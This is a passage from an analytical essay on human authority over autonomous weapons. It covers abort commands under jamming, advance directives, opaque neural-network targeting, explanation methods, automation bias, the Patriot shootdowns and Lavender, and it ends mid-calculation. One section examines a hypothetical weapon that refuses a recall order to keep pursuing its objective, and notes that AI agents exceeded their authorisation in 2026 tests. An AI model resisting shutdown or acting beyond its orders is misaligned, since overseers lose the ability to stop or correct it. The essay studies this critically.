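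Large numbers of weapons weaken a veto even when none of them is fast. Boulanin and colleagues cite Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke's staffing formula of one person per vehicle, one per payload and one safety officer. Ten drones with one payload each would need 21 people. Ukraine, which turned to drones partly because it was short of soldiers, would struggle to staff large swarms at that rate. Even a full crew may miss an error, because people who watch a machine for hours tend to stop paying attention.

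### Abort functions and lost links

Once a munition is in the air, the operator might abort the attack by sending the munition back to circling, directing it to empty ground or making it destroy itself at a safe height. Miller adds that an override is proper only if shutting the weapon down leaves its users no worse off than if they had never activated it. A munition circling over a field can meet that condition, but a ship's gun can't always do so. If the officer switches the gun off when an incoming missile is 3 kilometres away, the crew have already used up the time in which they could have tried another defence.

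Self-neutralising functions stop a weapon without a human command. Boulanin and colleagues report that some existing weapons deactivate, cancel their mission or self-destruct in situations outside their programming. A timer or a battery that runs down can also disable a weapon that lies in wait. Such functions are most valuable where supervision is impossible, as with landmines. Armies fenced off minefields and put up warning signs, but these did not keep civilians safe, and a 1997 treaty banned anti-personnel mines.

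A self-neutralising function responds only to conditions that its designers foresaw and its sensors can detect, such as the munition leaving the search area. A munition that senses only radar signals cannot detect a minibus stopping beside the antenna, so it will continue the attack.

An abort command needs a communications link, and jamming can cut that link long before the attack. In another illustrative case, a munition flies at 40 metres per second towards an area 120 kilometres away where the enemy is thought to have a radar. The flight takes 50 minutes, but enemy jamming covers the last 48 kilometres, so the munition is out of contact for the final 20 minutes. The operator's last chance to abort comes 30 minutes after launch. In the remaining time, a bus travelling at 60 kilometres an hour could reach the radar from up to 20 kilometres away by road.

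Her position is worse than it appears from the 20 minutes alone, because the munition has not yet found the radar when the link drops, so she has no proposed attack to examine. She could cancel the whole mission as a precaution before then, but she cannot veto the particular target, because the software selects it after the link is lost. A smaller search area and a shorter flight would narrow the gap but would not restore the link.

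Boulanin and colleagues wrote in 2020 that most loitering munitions were intended to operate under human supervision. But according to Ukrainian investigators, the drones that flew to Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 had no antennas for reaching an operator. Miller finds it very difficult to see why anyone would design a weapon that no human can override instead of one with an override. Jamming is one reason, because a manufacturer who expects the link to the operator to fail may see little point in paying for it.

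If a munition does have a link, its users must settle beforehand what it will do when the link fails. There are several possible defaults:

- It can continue the attack, in which case nobody has a veto.
- It can circle until contact returns, but it may run out of fuel first.
- It can turn back or destroy itself. No attack then takes place that a human could not have stopped.

Turning back protects human authority best, but it would let an enemy with a strong enough jammer stop every incoming munition. An army that fights under constant jamming therefore has a strong incentive to let its weapons continue the attack.

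One compromise is to let the munition continue only against a target that a person has already approved, and to make it abort otherwise. Terminal guidance, as in the Lupynis, follows the first part of this rule by continuing the attack on the target the pilot chose. The pilot keeps effective authority over what the drone attacks but can no longer call off the attack. That is a small loss over the last 500 metres, but it would be a large one over 48 kilometres, and the approved vehicle might have driven away by the time the drone arrived.

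### Would a weapon resist an abort command?

In the cases discussed so far, the abort command failed because it arrived too late or not at all. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) raises the more alarming possibility that a weapon might receive the command and not obey it. In its scenario, commanders try to recall an autonomous unit because the situation has calmed down. The unit's objective is to "defend at all costs", so it treats the recall as contrary to that objective and continues operating.

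Colijn and Podar cite no weapon that has behaved this way. They refer to *Corrigibility*, a 2015 paper by Nate Soares and colleagues about AI systems in general. For weapons, the claim is a hypothesis about future designs. It assumes that a system pursues its objective flexibly enough to treat an order as an obstacle, and that an abort command takes effect only if the same software accepts it. A seeker that compares radio signals with a stored profile cannot weigh its mission against a recall.

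The hypothesis is still worth taking seriously for more capable software. In tests during 2026, frontier AI agents, the most advanced general-purpose systems that carry out tasks by themselves, did more than they were authorised to do. This weakens the assumption that such software will stay within its orders, although exceeding orders is different from refusing to stop. An army that put similar software into a weapon would have good reason to send the abort command by a separate path, such as a circuit that disables the warhead without going through the targeting software.

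Ordinary faults are a more immediate concern. A munition has to check that an abort command is genuine, because otherwise the enemy could send a fake one. If a bad key or a garbled message makes the check fail, the munition will reject a real order from its own operator. To the operator, this might look like disobedience.

### Orders fixed in advance

If nobody can communicate with the weapon during the attack, humans have to exercise their authority before launch. In a chapter also titled *Meaningful Human Command*, the philosopher and cognitive scientist Kate Devitt proposes that they do this through a document called an advance control directive. She takes the idea from medicine, where patients use advance care directives to state which treatments they would want or refuse if they could no longer decide for themselves.

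A directive would describe the weapon and its vulnerabilities, the terrain and weather in which it may operate, the missions it may carry out and the law that applies. It would state the commander's goals and attitude to risk, and divide responsibility among the manufacturer, the commander and any subordinates near the weapon. It would also contain procedures for safety, recovering damaged equipment and keeping records.

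The commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they would slow down a very fast system so that people could examine each decision, and speed up an underwater vehicle that does almost nothing for weeks. During the mission, the system would compare its sensor readings with the scenarios in the directive and carry out the authorised response. Once back in contact, it would send the commander a record of what it had done.

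This procedure would improve on a simple launch order because it makes the commander consider specific situations and leaves evidence of what she authorised. Devitt also insists that a commander who received only part of the relevant information has not truly consented to the result. Devitt offers the directive as a method for states to develop and does not claim that it makes any particular weapon acceptable.

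Devitt acknowledges reasons for caution about her medical model, the advance care directive. There is a lot of evidence that these directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, because decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition and few conversations beforehand are detailed enough to cover what happens. She replies that machines, unlike patients, can have a restricted set of functions, and that planning may work for some of them. She adds that an autonomous system cannot change its mind about the agreement.

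That last feature is as much a weakness as a strength. A doctor or relative applying a care directive at the bedside can see that the situation is not the one the patient imagined, but nobody can make that check for a control directive once the link is gone. If children have moved into a building that the directive treats as a military post, the munition will follow the directive and attack. Devitt herself cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster.

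Hepworth and colleagues start from mission command, a tradition going back to the Prussian army that was meant to avoid such rigidity. A commander states the purpose, method and desired end state of an operation and leaves subordinates to decide how to get there. Subordinates can act when orders no longer fit the situation because they understand what the commander wanted. Hepworth and colleagues' "meaningful human command" would extend this relationship to machines.

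This is a sensible description of formal authority, since generals have never controlled each soldier's rifle. But mission command relies on the subordinate's judgement to make up for the commander's absence, and Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" when they ask whether machines can meet several of its principles. A lieutenant who finds a school where the map shows a barracks will normally understand that the order to destroy the barracks no longer applies. Current weapons can make this adjustment only if someone has anticipated the case and written a directive for it.

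### Is launching the weapon enough of a decision?

Defenders of deciding in advance point out that armies already do it. A commander who fires a missile at a distant airfield has decided on the attack, even though she can't affect the missile once it is in flight, and hardly anyone says that it is out of human control. Roorda (2015) likewise argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that the lawful use of autonomous weapons depends on humans deciding when and how to use them given the conditions at the time.

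Conditions may change between launch and impact, as people arrive, soldiers surrender and vehicles move. Boulanin and colleagues add that, unless someone is supervising with enough time to intervene, an autonomous weapon takes away the user's discretion to hold fire out of mercy or restraint when the law would permit the attack. Programming the weapon to recognise a white flag would not restore that discretion, because the person who wrote the rule would not be there to respond to anything it doesn't cover.

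Circumstances can also change after an ordinary long-range missile is launched. For example, a school party could walk into the airfield building it is about to hit. If that risk is tolerable, delay alone cannot make an autonomous weapon unacceptable. But a commander who fires a missile at a building knows the target in advance, so she can have it watched for a week, ask who uses it and choose the hour of the strike. A commander who sends a munition to search 400 square kilometres cannot do this for the place it will attack, because nobody knows where that will be. She does make a real decision at launch, but it covers a class of possible attacks, so she has less authority over the one that happens.

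### Verdicts by type of mission

For a planned strike on a fixed object, the authority problem is solved if people have chosen the object and someone can still withhold the weapon shortly before impact. The F-16 pilot may have a poor view, but identifiable people decide whether to attack that compound, and they have time to do so.

In missile defence, a human veto can solve the problem of authority when the crew face one missile and have 20 seconds to spare. A salvo leaves part of the problem unsolved, because the crew decide only when to switch the system on and off, and the machine handles the individual shots. This division of control is easier to accept over open sea than near a civilian air route.

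Humans keep effective authority over a munition that searches for its own target as long as the link holds, there are enough operators, and each has time to reject a proposed attack. If jamming breaks the link, their authority depends on what the munition is set to do by default. If it aborts, the decision stays with humans and the problem is solved, but armies in a war like Ukraine's are unlikely to accept the military disadvantage. If it continues against a target that someone has already approved, the problem is reduced. If it goes on to select a target by itself, the problem remains, because a directive signed before launch can narrow what it may attack but gives no one the power to stop it. That power matters most in a town, where a street can fill with people in a few minutes.

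## Understanding: what operators can know about an opaque system

The power to call off an attack is useful only to someone who can tell that the attack is going wrong. The crew of a weapon like the Harpy can quickly learn what will set it off and what it cannot detect. This is harder when a weapon finds its targets with a neural network, software that has learned from labelled pictures which patterns go with which objects. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists weapons, soldiers, tanks and aircraft among the things such networks can recognise in live sensor feeds. It also warns that a criticism of one type of military AI may not apply to another. Opacity, for example, comes from learned recognition, which many autonomous weapons do not use.

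The munition that uses a camera to search for radar vehicles does have it, and is the example here. Its testers had flown it only over desert.

### Who needs to know what

The developer needs to know why the network makes mistakes in order to correct them. The legal reviewer, who examines a new weapon before the armed forces adopt it, needs to know whether it can tell military targets from civilian objects, and in what conditions. The commander needs to know how the munition will behave in a specific attack, such as over a particular valley on a particular afternoon, with farms below and possibly enemy decoys. The operator has to judge whether the object on her screen is one of the things the munition misidentifies.

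Only the developer has to look inside the network, but the others depend on what she finds and passes on. During the Iraq War, a Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft. In *Algorithmic fog of war*, an article on opaque AI and the law of war, Kwik and van Engers write that one of the main causes was too little attention to finding weaknesses during design. The operators could have guarded against those weaknesses if anyone had told them.

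How much a commander must understand is unsettled. *Through a Glass, Darkly*, a paper on transparency in military AI, notes that clear guidelines are lacking and that off-the-shelf technology makes it harder for states to keep their promises that commanders will understand their systems. US policy calls for "appropriate understanding" among the relevant personnel, but the philosopher Nathan Wood points out in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) that the policy does not explore how they are to acquire it.

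### Why the network is hard to read

The munition's computer receives a camera picture as a grid of numbers, one for the brightness of each pixel. A small black-and-white picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 40,000 of them. Suppose the network's first layer has 1,000 units. Each unit has its own weight for each pixel, multiplies the pixel's number by that weight, and adds up the results. That layer alone has 40 million weights. Later layers do the same with the outputs of earlier ones, until the last layer produces a score between 0 and 1 for "radar vehicle". In this example, the munition attacks if the score is 0.90 or higher.

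A training program, not an engineer, set the weights. It ran thousands of labelled pictures through the network and, after each batch, shifted the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors.

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three forms of opacity. She was writing about systems such as spam filters and credit scoring, but all three affect the munition.

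- Secrecy. The manufacturer may refuse to show anyone its training pictures. *Conflict Contestable Military AI* describes a "double black box" in the military, where official secrecy comes on top of the system's own opacity and keeps outsiders from checking it.
- Technical illiteracy. The commander may receive the code, the weights and the pictures and be unable to make sense of them.
- The nature and scale of machine learning. An engineer with full access can print all 40 million weights and find none that stands for "antenna". The blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2016) describes this form as a mismatch between how humans and algorithms understand the world.

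A state can deal with secrecy by refusing to buy a weapon without its records, and with technical illiteracy by training officers or giving them advisers. But neither measure reveals what the weapon's neural network has learned to detect.

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera make a further distinction between opacity in practice and opacity in principle. A network is opaque in practice if competent people could understand it but for the number of connections, or if the maker retrains it every few weeks, so that each version is obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. It is opaque in principle if no one, including its developers, can understand it, for instance because its layers have no meaning that a human can identify. Software that rewrites itself during a mission is opaque in another way, because nobody can be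 certain afterwards which code was running.

Wood and Rebera hold that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque both in practice and in principle. The claim about practice is hard to dispute, but their case for opacity in principle is weaker. It rests on the fact that the network formed part of its own program, not necessarily with human oversight. This explains why nobody knows what the network has learned, but it does not prove that nobody could find out. Every weight can be inspected, and researchers may get better at interpreting them. The distinction makes no difference to a commander who has to decide immediately, but it matters more to a government choosing whether to fund research on interpreting networks or to keep them out of weapons.

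### Two ways to explain a decision

Explanation methods are meant to make a network's output intelligible without anyone having to read the weights. Suppose the munition's camera picks up a combine harvester in a snowy field, and the network gives it a score of 0.94, so the munition is about to attack a farmer. An engineer who later wants to know which parts of the picture mattered can cover them one at a time and see how the score changes.

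1. She runs the picture through the network and notes the score, 0.94.
2. She covers one small square with plain grey, runs the altered picture and notes the new score.
3. She subtracts the new score from the old. With the harvester's long unloading pipe covered, the score falls to 0.41, a drop of 0.53. With one patch of snow covered, it falls to 0.92, a drop of only 0.02.
4. She repeats this for every square and colours the picture by the size of the drop.

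If f(x) is the score for picture x, the importance of a square is:

importance = f(x) − f(x with the square covered)

The result is a heat map with a bright patch over the pipe. Faster methods avoid running the network hundreds of times by using calculus to work out how much the score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker.

A counterfactual explanation instead identifies a change that would have led to a different decision. Software searches for a picture x′ that is as close as possible to the original but scores too low for an attack:

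minimise the distance between x and x′, subject to f(x′) < 0.90

The software starts from the original picture and alters the pixels to lower the score, while keeping the total alteration small. Without further limits, it may return a faint speckle that no person would notice, which is a correct answer but useless to a commander. Engineers therefore restrict the search to changes that people can name, such as removing the pipe or replacing the ground. If the same harvester scores 0.55 on bare soil, the explanation is that the munition would have left it alone if there had been no snow.

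The heat map did not show this. Each patch of snow had little effect by itself, so the snow stayed dark on the map, although all of it together determined whether the system would attack. The counterfactual is also limited, because it covers only one change to one picture, and other changes might have lowered the score just as far.

### Do the explanations help?

Engineers call an explanation unfaithful when it misdescribes the network. One check is to scramble the network's weights and draw the heat map again. A map that depends on what the network has learned should no longer outline the harvester. If it still does, the method is only tracing edges in the photograph.

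Even a faithful explanation may not help anyone find a mistake. *Explainable AI in the military domain* (Wood, 2024) takes an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. Researchers made two heat maps of a picture of a dog, one showing a network's evidence that it was a Siberian husky and the other its evidence that it was a transverse flute. The maps were remarkably similar. A user who saw only the husky map would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog for good reasons, although nearly the same map accompanied an absurd answer. One picture cannot show how often heat maps mislead, but it does show that a map of where the evidence lies may reveal very little about how the network used that evidence.

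Explanations can also expose errors. For the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow behind them, a heat map would show a bright background and a dark animal. A developer can notice this pattern by looking through hundreds of maps, but an operator has only one map and perhaps sixty seconds to read it.

The more recent literature is mixed on whether explanations help. Wood's 2026 paper cites work finding that models with explanations can be just as opaque in function as models without them, and a growing body of research on using explanations to reduce risks in various fields. He says explanations could help an operator who already knows her system well, or could give her a false sense of security. He thinks only thorough empirical research on real teams, with and without explanations, can settle the question. An army that wants to count a heat-map display as a safety measure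 should first test whether its own crews reject more bad targets with it than without it.

### The legal case against opaque weapons

The law of war contains no rule against opaque software. Kwik and van Engers argue that a fully opaque weapon may still be unlawful, because a state that used one could not meet several obligations it already has. Their argument has four premises.

1. A state may not use a weapon that cannot distinguish civilian from military targets, so it has to satisfy itself beforehand that the weapon will do this reliably in the conditions it is meant for. On a strict reading that they adopt, more than a remote possibility of unforeseeable behaviour makes a weapon unlawful.
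2. Opacity stands in the way of that assurance. Conditions in the field differ from the training pictures, nobody can list every situation in which a complex system may fail, and engineers cannot correct a weakness that they cannot interpret.
3. A commander cannot apply the rules of proportionality and precautions if she doesn't know how the surroundings and the enemy's countermeasures affect the weapon.
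4. After a violation, the state must find the cause and prevent a repetition. With an opaque weapon the cause may stay unknown, especially if the weapon destroyed itself in the attack.

They conclude that many of these duties become difficult or impossible to fulfil, so "an argument could be made" that no state can use a fully opaque weapon and stay entirely within the law.

The second premise is the most vulnerable. Kwik and van Engers themselves note that the law does not require perfect accuracy, and that one isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. If the standard is overall performance, a state might gain enough assurance by testing the munition over many kinds of terrain, without learning how it works inside. The first premise does not rule out testing as a source of assurance, though how much assurance it can provide is a question of predictability.

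They also concede much of the third premise. A commander in the field has no time to audit an algorithm and could not alter it if she did. She needs a reasonable understanding of how the weapon will respond to her situation, and they accept the suggestion that knowing its inputs and outputs would probably be enough. The premise then becomes an argument for informing commanders about the weapon's behaviour, which is possible even with an opaque network.

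The fourth premise holds up best. Suppose the munition has attacked the harvester and 500 other munitions use the same software. Unless someone finds out that snow was the cause, the state can only withdraw them all or wait for another such attack. With a recording of the camera picture, investigators could look for the cause by running the picture through a copy of the network and varying the ground, but that is itself an explanation method.

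The conclusion is also limited to fully opaque systems, and opacity comes in degrees. If engineers can rank, even loosely, the features that drive a network's score, the argument against using it is weaker. Kwik and van Engers recommend building interpretability in from the start, but they acknowledge that a maker may have to freeze the software after development or remove the randomness that keeps an enemy from exploiting it, and may lose some performance. If the less interpretable munition hits fewer civilians, requiring the more interpretable one would mean more civilian deaths. They leave others to decide how to weigh interpretability against performance.

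### Wood's case against relying on explanations

Wood (2024) argues that explainable AI is useful to designers and troubleshooters but much less useful to the people who use a weapon in battle. Radar-hunting missiles and close-in guns usually contain no AI, and he argues that soldiers need only know when these weapons work and when they fail. He is also less worried about some opaque systems, such as software that flies a jet in a dogfight, because a mistake over the target is unlikely there even if the software's manoeuvres are hard to explain.

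If an opaque weapon flies without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. Explanations prepared in advance would have to cover every angle of approach, temperature and kind of light that might affect a decision. That list would be too long to use, and shortening it would leave out conditions that matter.

Wood sees a dilemma in providing explanations for supervised weapons. A brief explanation may omit the feature that the network got wrong, but a full one takes too long to read in combat and may require a computer scientist's training. He also fears that explanations will make armies careless, because commanders may think that anyone who can read the display can operate the weapon, or that a crew trained on one system can switch to another.

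Wood's position is less opposed to the legal argument than it first seems. He wants explanations in development and after accidents, which is where Kwik and van Engers want them most, and both sides think a commander needs to predict behaviour. His objection to advance explanations doesn't justify dismissing them altogether. No list can predict every decision the munition will make, but the developer doesn't need a complete one to discover a bad dependence, such as the one on snow, and turn it into an order not to launch over snow. The two sides still disagree over whether an army may use a weapon whose workings nobody can explain, provided that people know its behaviour well enough.

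### Knowing a weapon as a handler knows a dog

Armies already work with combatants whose thinking they cannot observe. A combat dog can act against orders, but a handler who has trained with it knows what distracts it and when to keep it on the leash. In a 2026 paper, Wood proposes that soldiers handle opaque weapons the same way. He thinks familiarity does more than transparency to create well-founded trust, and compares this to a tank commander sensing that something is wrong with her vehicle before she can identify the fault.

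Under the proposal, future handlers would join while the network is still in training. They would learn which pictures it trains on, see what mistakes it makes and how engineers correct them, and try to trick or break it. In the field, a handler would have a duty to refuse any strike she thought too dangerous. Afterwards, she would help find faults and have some say in retraining. Wood insists that an army cannot simply buy the finished system, just as a stranger cannot buy a trained dog and expect it to obey.

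Wood says the comparison fails in several ways. A dog's mistake affects one place, but a fault in shared software can affect every weapon that runs it. The causes also differ, since dogs err out of fear or frenzy and networks because of bad data or electronic attack. Soldiers may also grow too fond of their machines. One bomb-disposal soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a disabled robot. As a partial remedy, Wood proposes pairing the handler with the program, so that the machines are expendable and the army can copy the program into each replacement.

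Retraining may be the larger obstacle. If the maker updates the network every few weeks, the munition looks the same but may respond differently, and the handler's experience is partly out of date. Handlers also need to find out whether their hunches were right. A dog comes back to its handler after a task, but a munition that explodes 50 kilometres away may leave no record of what it hit, so a handler can fire a hundred of them and learn little.

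Wood and Rebera make a related case for trained judgement. They think good commanders notice things that no rulebook lists, and can apply this sensitivity to the machine itself. Their default is not to use an opaque weapon, and they think a commander should consider one only when she expects to run out of judgement, which they treat as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. For example, a commander might be coping with an enemy build-up but expect to be overwhelmed if a second front opened. If it did, she might hand over the interception of missiles and drones and keep the other decisions for herself.

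They also require anyone who deploys an opaque weapon to have at least some idea of how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how severe those mistakes could be. Someone with no such idea should not use the weapon, and someone with only a slight idea should confine it to a small area and a short time. A superior should take the choice away from an officer whose judgement is poor.

The minimum is sensible, and an army could write it into its orders now. The rule about running out of judgement is harder to follow. Wood and Rebera say that a commander who has delegated correctly should end the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise she delegated too early. But a commander who followed this rule would have no reserve for a surprise, and might set the weapon's limits when she is least fit to do so. It would be safer to set them while she is rested.

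### A situation the handler has never seen

Suppose a handler has worked with the camera-guided munition for six months over farmland. She was there when it learned to ignore harvesters, and she knows that it makes errors when the sun is low. Her unit now moves to a city where television crews have parked vans with satellite dishes outside a hospital, and no such vans appeared in the munition's training pictures.

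If she notices that the city is new, her experience helps her recognise what she doesn't know. Wood writes that people who really know a system also know that they cannot be sure how it will behave in a novel environment. She can advise the commander not to launch, which may save the camera crews. But she still cannot predict, from six months over farmland, what score the network will give a van with a dish on its roof.

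Now suppose she stays in the country and the enemy covers its lorries with a new kind of netting. The scene looks to her like last month's, so she feels no unease. But the network scores the pattern of the weave differently, and a civilian lorry under similar netting becomes a target. A dog handler can often see what frightens the dog, whereas the mismatch that makes a network opaque also means that the person watching may be unable to see the features that cause its errors. *Trust or Bust* (Cools and Maathuis, 2024), a review of 45 articles on autonomous weapons, describes AI systems as "brittle", liable to struggle with tasks only slightly different from those they were built for.

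An explanation might not help her in either case. Outside the hospital, the heat map would highlight the dish, which looks like a sound reason to attack. The plain camera picture would help, because anyone can see a television van in it. Under the netting, a heat map might show a bright patch on the cloth, which would give her grounds to abort if she knew that the munition was supposed to look for antennas.

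### Verdicts by role

The problem is smaller for the developer, who can use explanation methods and varied pictures to find shortcuts such as the snow, then retrain the network. She cannot confirm that she has found them all, and no one can yet fully explain why a large network gives the scores it does.

The legal reviewer's problem is solved for weapons that follow stated rules. She can tell from the Harpy's design, for example, how it will respond to a signal. If a weapon uses a learned network, the manufacturer can reduce the problem, but not solve it, by handing over the training data and error records. She can then approve the munition with conditions, including a ban on using it over snow or in towns until someone has tested it there. If the manufacturer refuses, she can withhold approval.

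A commander can know enough about an opaque weapon without understanding its mechanism if she uses it in conditions close to those in which others have studied it, and if they have told her its known mistakes. The problem remains open in unfamiliar conditions. Neither explanations nor trained judgement will give her the missing knowledge there, though judgement may lead her not to use the weapon.

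The problem of understanding is smaller when the operator has a clear picture of the proposed target, time to look at it and experience of the munition's mistakes. Handler training is a promising way to give her that experience, but the case for it still rests on analogy. Automation bias can also lead a well-informed operator to accept a bad target. An operator whose munition is out of contact knows nothing about the particular attack while it is happening, and for her the problem remains unsolved.

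## Understanding: whether a human supervisor catches the machine's errors

An operator may have a clear picture of the target, time to study it and a working abort button, and still fail to stop a mistaken attack. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Psychologists call it an error of commission when an operator acts on a wrong output, for example by approving an attack on a combine harvester that the munition has labelled a radar. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine has raised no alarm, as when a ship's crew overlook an incoming missile that their console hasn't flagged.

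People also reject correct output, a mistake known as algorithm aversion. In 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. As Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian. Under extreme stress, the crew replaced that identification with their own wrong one, a mistake that an order to distrust the machine would have made worse.

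The roboticist Noel Sharkey explains such failures by the difference between automatic and deliberate reasoning. People catch a ball by automatic reasoning, which is fast and effortless, but they need deliberate reasoning, which is slow and takes attention, to work out whether destroying a lorry is worth the risk to the house beside it. In Sharkey's account, people who reason automatically suppress doubt, favour what they already believe and overlook missing evidence. A supervisor who sees the word "radar" over a blurred vehicle will tend to see a radar, and may not wonder why there are no soldiers around it. Sharkey objects to weapons that give a person only a short time to veto an attack, because she will have to rely on automatic reasoning. But the handler who feels uneasy about her munition before she can explain why is also reasoning automatically, and her unease may be justified.

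Deliberate reasoning needs attention, which fades over a long watch. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. A reliable machine adds to the problem. A 2016 review of experiments, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. So improving a weapon's software can make its supervisor worse at catching the errors that remain.

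### The Patriot shootdowns

People were operating the Patriot batteries that shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. In March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. Its software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's request for a friendly identification signal received no reply. In April the Patriot system misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

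The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes the two accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made the first error, and it went uncorrected because established practice favoured the automatic settings. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado did roughly what the army had trained them to do. An army that wants its crews to question a machine has to train them to do so, and accept that they will sometimes be slower to fire at a real missile.

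### What experiments have found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, respond to such aids. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from details such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which they had ten or seven seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. They gave an answer, usually received advice, and could then keep their answer or switch. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They also varied at random whether the advice was right.

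They switched 23% of the time. After adjusting for other differences, Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a modest AI background switched in 25% of rounds with AI advice, compared with 20% for those with the least background and 16% for those with the most. People who were better at the task also switched less often. Those with a perfect practice score switched in 18% of rounds with AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who had got every practice round wrong.

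These figures measure reliance, which differs from automation bias because someone who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well. The rise from 20% to 25% may therefore include good decisions as well as bad ones. It is still a reason for caution about short courses, since an officer who has had one introductory lecture on AI may trust it more than one who has had none.

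Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated civilians aged 25 or under from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on that advice in 3.9% of trials and the civilians in 9%. Counting only trials with wrong advice and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

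West Point's training is a plausible cause, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect. The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of practice rounds right against the civilians' 52%, although the comparison adjusts for this. They also took the test three years later, after AI tools had become far more common. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), whether it was an AI or a human. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. That would be true in an army with sound test reports, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was no more likely to be right.

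Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that aversion is much more common than bias. The 45% figure is doubtful, because they say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their trial count is too high for that. The 236 cadets each did five easy rounds and got AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 520 trials with advice. The analysis has 516, so it seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. A cadet who kept a correct answer in one of those rounds would count as having rejected correct advice.

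Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky used a more realistic setting for *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a close replica of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of civilian harm. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that he and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

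It is good evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to computers more than to people, but weaker evidence that they catch errors. An officer who approved nine out of ten bad targets from a colleague and eight out of ten from a machine would trust the machine less, but she would still catch few errors from either. The same caution applies to explanations. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features that explained the software's recommendations made participants less averse to it and more thoughtful about its advice. Reducing their aversion is an improvement only if the additional strikes they approve are ones they should approve.

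*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports an experiment in which trainee officers in Australia acted as gunners covering a patrol. Each watched twelve video clips of a person who produced a weapon or a harmless object, and decided whether to shoot. Software labels on the screen were correct, incorrect or absent. The 54 trainees who saw clear footage decided correctly 78% of the time, and the 27 who saw darker, blurred footage did so 69% of the time. The labels made no significant difference in either group. Many trainees mistook an oddly shaped camera for a rifle, and a correct label did not reliably fix the mistake. Trainees also stayed confident when they were wrong.

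Only 27 people took part in the blurred round, so a moderate effect could easily have gone undetected. The Australian Army Research Centre also warns that it would be hasty to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real combat.

None of this research tested a tired supervisor on a long watch. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes and the Australian session about 20. In both aircraft experiments the advice was wrong about as often as it was right, so participants had no long run of good advice to make them careless. They also gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the machine's classification first. The experiments may well therefore underestimate how often a crew would accept a wrong target late in a long shift.

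### Lavender

Supervisors using Lavender, an Israeli decision-support system, were reportedly under far greater pressure. Approving its output is the same kind of task as supervising a weapon that proposes its own targets. According to +972 Magazine, as relayed by Responsible Statecraft, Lavender scored every person in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a Hamas militant. Israeli intelligence officers told the magazine in April 2024 that they sometimes spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that it was a man. They said they did this even though they knew the system was wrong in about one case in ten.

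The Israeli military denied this account. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports of decisions in seconds were probably incorrect. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders were willing to accept.

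Neither side has published records of how long the reviews took, so the 20-second figure remains an allegation by people who say they did the work. A directive requiring an independent examination doesn't prove that one took place. If commanders had decided that a certain score was good enough, reviewers who approved quickly would have been following a policy rather than showing automation bias, and the policy would be what needed correcting.

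According to a Washington Post article carried by the NZ Herald, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate whether intelligence came from human analysts or from AI. A general who distrusted the software would not have known which reports to question.

### When most alarms are false

A supervisor's task also depends on how rare real targets are. Suppose a munition's camera passes over 1,000 vehicles, of which 10 are radars. Its detector finds 95% of the radars and wrongly flags 2% of the other vehicles. Those figures sound excellent, but they produce the following alarms:

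Correct alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5

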